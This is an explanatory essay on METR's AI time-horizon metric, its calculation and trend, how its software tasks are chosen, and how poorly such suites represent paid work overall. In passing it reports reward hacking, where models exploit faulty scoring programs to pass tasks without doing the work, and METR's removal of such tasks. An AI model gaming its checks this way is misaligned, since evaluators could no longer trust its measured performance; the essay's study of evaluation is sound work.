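# How well software and research-engineering task suites represent economically valuable work

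## What is a task horizon, and what would make its tasks representative?

A task-completion time horizon measures AI capability as a length of human working time. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced it in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, had AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length, in human time, at which each system succeeds half the time. For the best systems, that length has grown exponentially since 2019, and METR's chart of the growth is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the chart helped set off campaigning for a slowdown in AI development, and they presume it has also persuaded many people that investment in AI will pay. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post the chart usually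 mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

The tasks behind the chart come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, has precise instructions and ends in a result that a program can score. Most people do other kinds of work, so a conclusion about the economy follows only if these tasks represent that work too, and whether they do depends largely on what "represent" means.

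### From timed humans to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the original suite of 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), for this suite, and each is a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds. A person needs about three seconds to say which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a trade-simulation tool run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

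To measure how long each task takes people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The original paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human completion time for a task; for 21 tasks without baselines, the researchers estimated it. They then tested agents, which are AI models that run with tools in a loop so they can act over many steps. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR converted every graded score into a success or a failure using a threshold meant to represent human performance.

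METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, which most people call "the horizon". The length sensitivity, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human completion time multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β).

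Take an agent with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 25-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 77%. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer, and the rate is about 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. That is a factor of five, so the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The example is close to what METR measured. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. (In a research note of March 2026 METR (2026) writes the same curve with natural logarithms, and there the example's β would be 0.87.)

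A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks of similar length but very different difficulty, and doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on each one. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing some of the two-hour tasks with easier or harder ones would therefore change the average.

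The shape of the curve is also in some doubt. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

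### The trend

In the March 2025 paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (early 2025). A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which already hinted at acceleration.

Later measurements confirmed the hint. In January 2026 METR (2026) released TH1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, up from 14. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, estimated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By then, though, the best models were reaching the limit of what the suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours,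 and said she did not take the number literally. In May METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

The answer was TH2, a set of longer and more open-ended tasks reported on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Measured on TH1.1 and TH2 together, the task horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well past the 16-hour mark, so the figure relies on the new tasks. *METR's Updated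 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the lengths of those tasks as estimates of how long people would take.

### What a horizon is not

A horizon of a week means that the tasks would take a human a week, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work unattended for that long. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs would understand.

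A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs, or of working hours, that AI can take over. The curve gives the chance of success at a given task length, but calculating a share would also require knowing how many tasks of that length people do. METR adds that the people it timed had no prior context for the tasks, so an eight-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer eight hours, and an employee who knows the project may need far less. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

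Even within software, a 100-minute horizon does not mean that every task under 100 minutes is safe to hand over. In a note METR published about nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors wrote that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The fitted curve puts the agent in the worked example at 98% on tasks of about one minute, but the curve isn't reliable that far out. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them with faulty scoring. METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

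### Representative of what?

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, D. An AI's success curve is its average success rate on tasks from D that take people a time t, and its horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half. GPT-5's horizon therefore depends on the distribution of tasks used to measure it. Judging whether a suite is representative requires naming a target population of tasks and asking whether the suite produces the same result as that population would.

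People who discuss METR's chart often shift between at least three categories of work that its tasks might represent. The narrowest is software work, which covers everything programmers and machine-learning engineers are paid to do, including the parts that depend on knowing a particular code base. A wider category is all work done at a computer, including that of people such as accountants, lawyers, designers and administrators. The widest is all paid work, including nursing, driving and construction. A suite could be a fair sample of software work but a very poor sample of the other two categories. METR doesn't claim that its tasks represent all paid work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

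Because the definition fixes the length first, a suite needs the right mixture of work at each length but does not have to match how common short and long tasks are in the target. Getting that mixture right is hard with so few tasks, and METR's March 2026 note acknowledges that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result.

The suite can also give the right growth rate for a horizon in other work but the wrong level. The level is the horizon's length at a given date, and the growth rate is how fast it lengthens, usually given as a doubling time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a horizon of 100 minutes in coding and two minutes in bookkeeping, and that both double every six months. Two years later they are 1,600 minutes and 32 minutes. The bookkeeping horizon is 50 times shorter throughout, so the two trends are parallel lines on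 a logarithmic chart. Someone who used the coding measurements to estimate bookkeeping would get the growth rate right but the level wrong. At the start, they would expect the AI to complete half of all 100-minute bookkeeping tasks, when with a β of 0.6 it would complete about 3%.

Matching a population's level is a stronger requirement than matching its growth rate. A suite with the right level at every date also has the right growth rate, but a suite can have the right growth rate while its level is off by a constant factor. That factor still matters to a forecaster because it amounts to a delay. A factor of 50 is plausible, since the METR author's note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software.

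In the same example, the mix of tasks strongly affects the level of the horizon. If each domain supplies half the tasks at every length, the combined horizon is 14 minutes, a length at which the AI succeeds at 84% of coding tasks and 16% of bookkeeping tasks. With nine coding tasks for every bookkeeping task, the same AI has a pooled horizon of 79 minutes, and with the proportions reversed it has one of two and a half minutes. Each of these pooled horizons doubles every six months. A single horizon for "all paid work" would therefore depend heavily on how its author weighted the occupations, but its growth rate would not, as long as the horizons in all the domains grow at the same rate. Whether they do is an empirical question, and a domain with a flat trend would make the growth rate depend on the weights too.

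Within METR's own data, the growth rate of the horizon is much more robust than its level. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the suite happens to contain easy tasks at some length, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the trend line shifts up without changing slope. In a test on their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the people who maintained it. Measuring such tasks by maintainers' time would shrink the horizon on them by the same factor, but would not change the doubling time if the factor stayed constant. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in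 either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

This reassurance applies only to errors that are the same at every length. An error that grows with length changes the slope of the line, and so does a mix of tasks that changes with length. If the short tasks in the invented suite were mostly bookkeeping and the long ones mostly coding, the pooled horizon would grow faster than the horizon in either domain. METR's author argues that such errors cannot matter much to the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. His argument is arithmetically sound, since that span is about 13 doublings and overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two would add one more.

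Errors in the human times matter more for the recent trend. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of just under five hours to a 40-hour working week takes only three doublings, and a twofold error in the human times for long tasks would account for one of them. The human times are also weakest for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1. The error could instead make growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data to check.

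## How are the tasks chosen, and what does the choice leave out?

METR's researchers looked for tasks that would capture the skills of research and software engineering, rather than sampling tasks from the work people do for pay.

METR focuses on software more to assess risk than to represent the economy. Kwa and colleagues open their paper by warning that a capable AI could develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control, and they note that many AI companies have promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. METR still gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues concerns capabilities that could speed up AI research. That research consists largely of programming and running experiments, so software tasks are a sensible place to look for warning signs, regardless of how well they represent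 the economy. The choice was also practical, because models handled text better than images. Most HCAST tasks therefore need no visual ability, and an agent can solve all of them by typing commands into a terminal.

### Three sets of tasks

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, makes up more than half of the original suite. Its 97 tasks cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Each consists of written instructions, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long; some code, data or documentation to start from; and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. The easiest tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Tasks that take experts several hours include repairing a subtle fault in PyTorch, a widely used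 machine-learning library.

Many HCAST tasks are variations on one another, and Kwa and colleagues group the 97 into 46 families. In one family, the agent has to make crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make one can probably make the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

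METR recorded the screens of the contractors it timed on HCAST and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were successes that METR could use.

RE-Bench's seven tasks are open-ended, and people had eight hours to get the best score they could. One task is to recover as much performance as possible from a language model whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) are in the wrong order. Another is to turn GPT-2 into a chatbot, and a second language model judges how often the chatbot's answers beat those of two simpler versions. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

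SWAA covers the shortest actions, because HCAST starts at about a minute and METR also wanted to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some of its tasks are multiple-choice decisions, such as which of four files probably contains a password, or which team at a company should look into an alert. Others involve filling in one missing word of code or doing a piece of arithmetic. METR's own employees provided the human baselines, using a web app that stopped timing as soon as they answered. METR wrote 71 tasks before running any model on them, then dropped the ones that more than one person failed, which left 66.

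### A handful of tasks at the frontier

The tasks are unevenly spread across lengths. METR aimed SWAA at the range from 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suite provides little information about models whose horizons fall in between. For most of 2025, until Claude Opus 4.5 came out late in the year, the best models had horizons between about one and four hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, the original suite has just 14 tasks in that range. Six of them take two to four hours, and most of those six are capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. Another 14 tasks take eight hours or more, and half of those are the machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench.

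With so few tasks, one odd group can distort a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, succeeded at about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour ones. Those rates suggest a horizon of about two hours, but the run of failures lowered the fitted curve's estimate to 59 minutes. The critique's explanation is that Anthropic may have avoided training its models to hack, in which case the horizon partly measured a safety policy. That is a guess, which six tasks of mostly one kind can't confirm or rule out.

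A commenter on the critique questioned whether METR's choice of task lengths had created the exponential trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the whole suite, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet METR's method gave Opus 4.5 a horizon twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's. Five percentage points is eight or nine tasks out of 170, before weighting. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, attributed the trend to two facts: the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each equal gain in score therefore adds about the same number of doublings to the horizon. If longer tasks really are harder for models, a different spread of lengths would have changed the raw scores but not the horizons, so the trend isn't an artifact of the spread. At the frontier, however, a doubling can depend on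 a few tasks. One of the original paper's authors, also replying to the critique, listed the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons people overrate or misread horizons.

### From TH1.1 to TH2

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. All the added tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. The tasks that METR removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs, or loopholes that made it easy for a model to get the score without doing the work (reward hacking). Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the resulting 228 tasks.

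The enlargement was also an unplanned test of how much the choice of tasks matters. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones: one version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had also switched testing software, but it compared the old and new software on the same tasks and found that the switch explained only a small share of the change. It concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, and the two estimates use somewhat different sets of models. Still, adding tasks of the same type from the same source shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth. Adding tasks from accounting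 or nursing could change it by much more, in either direction.

The tasks that determined the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November update added the longer tasks of TH2 and relaxed one of the suite's basic rules. Newsroom America describes two tasks. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge how useful they are, which no program can do. In the other, models score philosophical arguments. Models have so far done worse on such tasks than on coding.

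### What the filters remove

Work has to meet several conditions to be included in a suite like this. Most of these conditions are hard to avoid, because the test has to treat people and machines alike and METR repeats it for each new model. But each condition excludes some kinds of work, and most make the remaining tasks easier for AI.

The tasks have to run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. That rules out physical work, most work done in graphical programs, and jobs that depend on live systems, such as keeping a busy website running. In a typical METR task, only the agent changes the files, whereas in a real project other people keep changing things too. METR also favored text-based work because models were good at it, which should lengthen measured horizons.

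No task can require working with other people. This excludes selling, managing, teaching, negotiating and a good deal of software work, such as asking a colleague what an ambiguous request meant. Kwa and colleagues expect that coordinating or competing with others would make tasks harder, so leaving it out should lengthen horizons too. But it could also shorten them somewhat, because people on shared projects spend much of their time in meetings or waiting for replies, and a task that is long for that reason might be fairly easy for an AI.

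The tasks also have to be ones that someone can write down. Whoever writes the instructions has already decided what needs doing and what counts as finished, and for a product designer or a senior engineer, that decision may be the hardest part of the job. The work that remains is easier for a model than typical work of the same length, which again makes measured time horizons longer.

Each task needs a result that a program can score, which excludes most writing, design and advice. It also excludes some programming, since a test can check that code runs but not whether colleagues will be able to maintain it. The tasks that remain need answers in a fixed format and leave less room for judgment. These restrictions favor the models, and METR has found that their performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. A faulty scoring program may reject good work, which shortens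 measured horizons, or accept a reward hack, which lengthens them. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for hacks before publishing a result.

Tasks have to be practical to repeat. METR now runs each one six times per model, or about a thousand runs altogether, so no task can require much money, computing or calendar time. This rules out clinical trials, marketing campaigns and training a large AI model. RE-Bench uses smaller versions of such work. In one of its tasks, people predict the best design for a language model by experimenting only with training runs at least 50 times smaller than the one they are predicting. Tasks that are practical to repeat also tend to allow for mistakes. METR included very few that a single mistake would ruin, partly to reduce the cost of human baselines. This should also lengthen horizons, because an agent that can recover from its errors will complete longer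 tasks. But METR limits the time and the amount of text that an agent can use in a run, which makes a model's horizon too short if the limit stops it when it would have finished. METR checks for this.

A contractor who has never seen the project has to be able to do the task. This rules out much paid work, including the upkeep of any large code base and most dealings with long-standing clients. For a separate experiment, METR took an issue from its own code that had a title and one sentence of description. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and produced a fix that still needed changes. Agents also start without context, so excluding work like this makes them look better. The contractors' slowness also lengthens agents' measured time horizons, because METR counts the contractors' time as the length of the task. In a sample of recordings, contractors doing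 5-to-15-minute tasks spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Finally, someone has to know how long each task takes. For the original suite, METR made sure that at least one person, often a member of its own staff, had completed each task. This excludes unsolved problems and research that may lead nowhere. Leaving out tasks that people can't complete probably lengthens horizons. METR's timing method has the opposite effect, because it averages only the successful attempts and so makes tasks look shorter than they are. That is why horizons rose when ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues think that this bias is greatest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

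When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an expert's guess. It did this for about 12% of the original tasks and, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, for 29% of those in TH1.1 (about 66 tasks). Experts can guess too high or too low, so the effect could be in either direction. Cotra, who works at METR, says one reason recent estimates are much noisier than those of 2025 is that guesses are common among the long tasks.

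These conditions probably don't lengthen horizons by the same factor at every task length, so they may distort the growth rate as well as the level. Many ten-minute jobs involve nobody else and need little background, but hardly anyone works for a month from written instructions without asking a question or having the goal change. So the suite's longest tasks are probably less typical of work of their length than its shortest tasks are. That would inflate the newest models' horizons the most and make growth look too fast. The bias from counting only successful attempts also grows with task length but works in the other direction, and Kwa and colleagues say it may be making them underestimate the pace of improvement. The suite can't show which effect is larger, because the comparison would require the work it leaves out.

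Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, considers the suite fairly representative of software tasks that are well defined, measurable and low in context, and that people can do without a graphical interface. He makes no claim about average knowledge work, and he worries much more about whether HCAST-like tasks resemble real life than about whether HCAST is a fair sample of them. He speculates that horizons on most other software tasks are probably within a factor of about ten of the suite's. If he is right and the factor stays constant, the gap is at most a little over three doublings, or about a year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

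### Tests designed to defeat AI

Benchmark builders often discard questions that current models answer correctly, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Kwa and colleagues cite two benchmarks whose makers did this systematically, by filtering problems against the best models of the time: HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions).

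Filtering of this kind should shorten measured horizons, because the remaining questions are harder for AI than other questions that take people equally long. It should also make their later growth look faster than it is. Scores start near zero because of the filtering, then rise steeply because the model got some of the remaining questions wrong through bad luck or a peculiar weakness, neither of which the next model will necessarily share.

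METR mostly avoided choosing tasks because models find them hard. It wrote the SWAA tasks without looking at how models did on them, and it selected most HCAST tasks for realism, not maximum difficulty. When models began to pass most of the suite, it added longer tasks and kept the ones models could already do. It also removed tasks that were easy to reward-hack. This lowers the models' scores, but the successes it excludes came from exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

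### Are benchmarks built where progress is about to happen?

More generally, benchmarks may be concentrated in fields where AI is about to improve fastest. A test on which every model scores zero teaches researchers little, so they have reason to build tests in areas where models are starting to succeed, which are also likely to be the areas where progress is about to be fastest. METR's preference for text over images is a mild example. The horizons measured in such areas could be accurate and still exaggerate the growth rate for work as a whole.

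AI companies' training priorities could strengthen the effect. The topics of HCAST's tasks are public, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, most of those between an hour and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has explicitly targeted both skills in its Codex coding models. A company that trained on more such tasks would raise its models' measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to. Because there are so few tasks in this band, one or two extra successes would make a visible difference. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the suite "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on". It doesn't accuse the companies of training for METR's chart, and they have commercial reasons to want models that can code.

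METR can score its tasks automatically because a program can recognize success, and that also makes similar tasks good material for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times and its developers reward the attempts that succeed, which is much easier when a program can identify them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three measures on which it found faster progress lie mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models no external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, too little to rule out a change.

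This evidence fits the suspicion without proving it. The main evidence against it is METR's finding of similar exponential trends in several other domains. But METR took those trends largely from existing benchmarks, whose builders had the same reasons to choose fields where AI was improving. A better test would use tasks selected without regard to what AI can do, such as jobs clients have paid freelancers to do, or a sample from a list of each occupation's tasks.

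## How much paid work resembles the tasks?

Few people do software work for a living. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, with average pay of $69,770 a year. Software and web developers, programmers and testers held 2.15 million of those jobs, or 1.4%. They earned about twice the average and received 2.8% of all wages. METR's tasks also cover machine learning and cybersecurity. Adding data scientists, information security analysts and computer research scientists brings the total to 1.7% of jobs and 3.4% of wages. The official group of computer and mathematical occupations, which also includes help-desk staff, network administrators and actuaries, had 3.4% of jobs and 5.8% of wages.

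These figures come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed and most farms. In its household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds about 6.4 million computer and mathematical workers, compared with 5.3 million in the employer survey, but 6.4 million is still only about 4% of the workforce.

The largest occupation is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million jobs, twice as many as developers, programmers and testers combined. Retail salespersons and fast food workers come next, with 3.9 million each. Eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than the national average, the exceptions being registered nurses and general managers.

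Wages are arguably better weights than headcounts for "economically valuable" work. Weighting by wages instead of jobs doubles software's share, but it also raises management's from 7% to 15%. Job titles are only a rough guide to the work people do. Developers spend part of their week on things that no METR task includes, and many scientists, engineers and financial analysts write code.

### Work that needs only a computer

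A more generous comparison would include all work that people can do from home, since an AI without a body could at least attempt it. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) provides the standard estimate of 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages. It used surveys from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. It classified an occupation as impossible to do at home if it met any of 15 conditions, such as workers walking or running for most of the day, using email less than once a month, or rating the handling of objects as very important.

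| Occupational group | Share of US jobs, May 2025 | Share of the group's jobs that people could do at home |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 11.4% | 65% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.8% | 3% |
| Sales | 8.6% | 28% |
| Management | 7.2% | 87% |
| Business and financial operations | 6.8% | 88% |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 100% |

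The middle column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) and the last from Dingel and Neiman, who used 2018 employment. Applying their shares to all 22 groups in the 2025 figures again shows that people could do 37% of jobs from home. Computer and mathematical jobs account for only 3.4 of those 37 percentage points, so more than nine in ten of the jobs that could be done from home are in other groups.

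Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because they ignored characteristics that make working from home difficult but not impossible. For example, they counted 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable would lower the total by about six points. The figure is also sensitive to the cutoffs. When Wiebe moved them by half a point on the surveys' five-point scales in *How many jobs can be done remotely?* (2025), he got figures from 25% to 59%. In practice, Americans worked about 26% of their paid full days from home in July 2026 (WFH Research, 2026).

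An occupation can mix remote and in-person work, so newer estimates look at individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used a stricter filter, counting only tasks that workers do on a computer, and kept 2,131 of O*NET's 18,796 tasks, or 11%.

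However, a share of listed tasks does not measure a share of working time, because O*NET lists a task once whether every worker in the occupation does it daily or a few do it once a year. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of ten important tasks from O*NET's list for their occupation they regularly did. The answers varied widely from task to task.

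All of these estimates are far too high as measures of how much work resembles METR's suite. Running a department, settling an insurance claim and teaching a class by video are all remote work, but none would pass METR's filters. Nobody has measured the share of paid work that would, but it is probably a few percent at most, because few people write software for a living and the filters exclude much of their work.

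### Mapping benchmarks onto occupations

METR's suite is fairly typical of AI benchmarks in this respect. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They chose benchmarks in which an agent acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser and at least some tasks correspond to real work. The sample includes several well-known software benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bug reports from open-source projects, but none of METR's three sets.

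Many benchmarks contain thousands of near-identical tasks, so the researchers drew small batches from each benchmark until new batches stopped adding variety, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then matched each task to entries in two O*NET lists. The first covers 23 families of occupations, with the occupations and tasks inside them, and the second covers 41 work activities that occur across occupations, such as getting information or caring for others. People who checked a sample of 90 tasks agreed with the model about nine times in ten. Finally, the researchers compared the number of benchmark tasks in each category with official data on employment and pay.

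The benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly in the computer and mathematical family of occupations. Wang and colleagues put that family at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the official 3.4%, so the imbalance is worse than they report. Some neglected fields, including personal care, which is also poorly paid, consist largely of physical work that these benchmarks could hardly cover. Others are mostly digital. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, which is a fifth of its share of jobs and a tenth of its share of wages. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering is 71% digital and gets 0.7%.

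Wang and colleagues also report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the first list and 85.4% of the second, or 13 of the 23 families and 35 of the 41 activities. This is a very lenient measure, since a single task is enough to cover a family. Even so, SWE-bench covers only three families with its 2,294 tasks. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that professionals wrote from their own work, covers 11 with the 220 tasks in its public subset. So breadth depends much more on the source of the tasks than on their number.

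Two activities, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues say they account for only about 5% of human employment. Both are ordinary parts of most jobs. Their share is small because the calculation spreads each occupation's workers over all 41 activities according to their importance. An average activity would get 2.4% on this basis, and these two get 3.1% and 2.4%. The benchmarks lack the rest of those jobs, above all dealing with other people, which gets very little coverage although nearly every occupation involves it.

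A second mapping, in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers many more benchmarks (452), including plain question-and-answer tests. It has benchmarks for only 24 of the 41 activities, and the other 17 are physical or managerial. Even a benchmark matched to an activity may not test the activity itself. The mapping assigns 21 benchmarks to "Assisting and Caring for Others", but many of them are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that doesn't require a model to help anyone.

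Wang and colleagues accept that a task can be relevant to an occupation without being representative of it, and that benchmarks often simplify the work they imitate. They blame the imbalance on researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. They also give the best argument for tolerating it, which is that software can do work in many other fields, so an AI that programs well may be useful far outside the software industry. How useful it would be there is an empirical question that counting tasks can't settle.

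### Most of the hours are in the long tasks

Even if a suite covers the right occupations, its tasks could be the wrong length. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares METR's tasks with two other collections. One consists of 246 issues that experienced open-source developers worked on in their own projects during a METR study in early 2025. The other is the full version of GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

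| Collection | Median task | Three-quarters are shorter than | Longest task | Share of hours in tasks over 4 hours | Share of hours in tasks over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.1 (96 tasks with measured human times) | 0.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 18.5 hours | 74% | 37% |
| Developers' own issues | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 10 hours | 32% | 10% |
| GDPval | 4 hours | 8 hours | 605 hours | not published | not published |

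The median GDPval task is ten times as long as the median TH1.1 task, and the true gap is wider because Tadepalli left out METR's very short software actions. Part of the difference comes from how the tasks were timed. METR timed people who earned a bonus for speed, while the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks reported how long those tasks take, and other professionals reviewed the figures. None of the three collections is a random sample of work. METR asked the developers for issues of two hours or less and had them split up longer ones, so the collection of their issues has few long tasks.

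The last two columns count hours, which gives a very different picture from counting tasks. In TH1.1, only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, but those 15 contain 74% of the hours. To see why, imagine 90 tasks of ten minutes and ten tasks of five hours. The long ones are a tenth of the tasks, but they take 50 of the 65 hours, or 77%. In general,

share of hours in tasks longer than T = (share of tasks longer than T) × (their average length ÷ the average length of all tasks)

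Tasks longer than T are almost always longer than average, so they make up a larger share of hours than of tasks. In TH1.1, tasks over four hours account for 16% of the tasks but 74% of the hours, because they are nearly five times as long as the average task.

An AI that could complete every task of up to four hours and none longer would therefore complete 84% of these tasks but do only 26% of the work, measured in hours. On the developers' issues, the same AI would do 68% of the work. So the same time horizon can cover very different shares of the work in two collections of software tasks.

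Tadepalli uses the hours to estimate how quickly longer horizons automate AI research. He assumes that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's, and that above four hours the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). His central estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining work. The estimate depends on those 15 long tasks, none of which has a measured time above 18.5 hours. His range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87, implies 30% to 73% per doubling. Nobody has even this much data for the economy as a whole. O*NET rates how important each task is to an occupation but doesn't record how long it takes.

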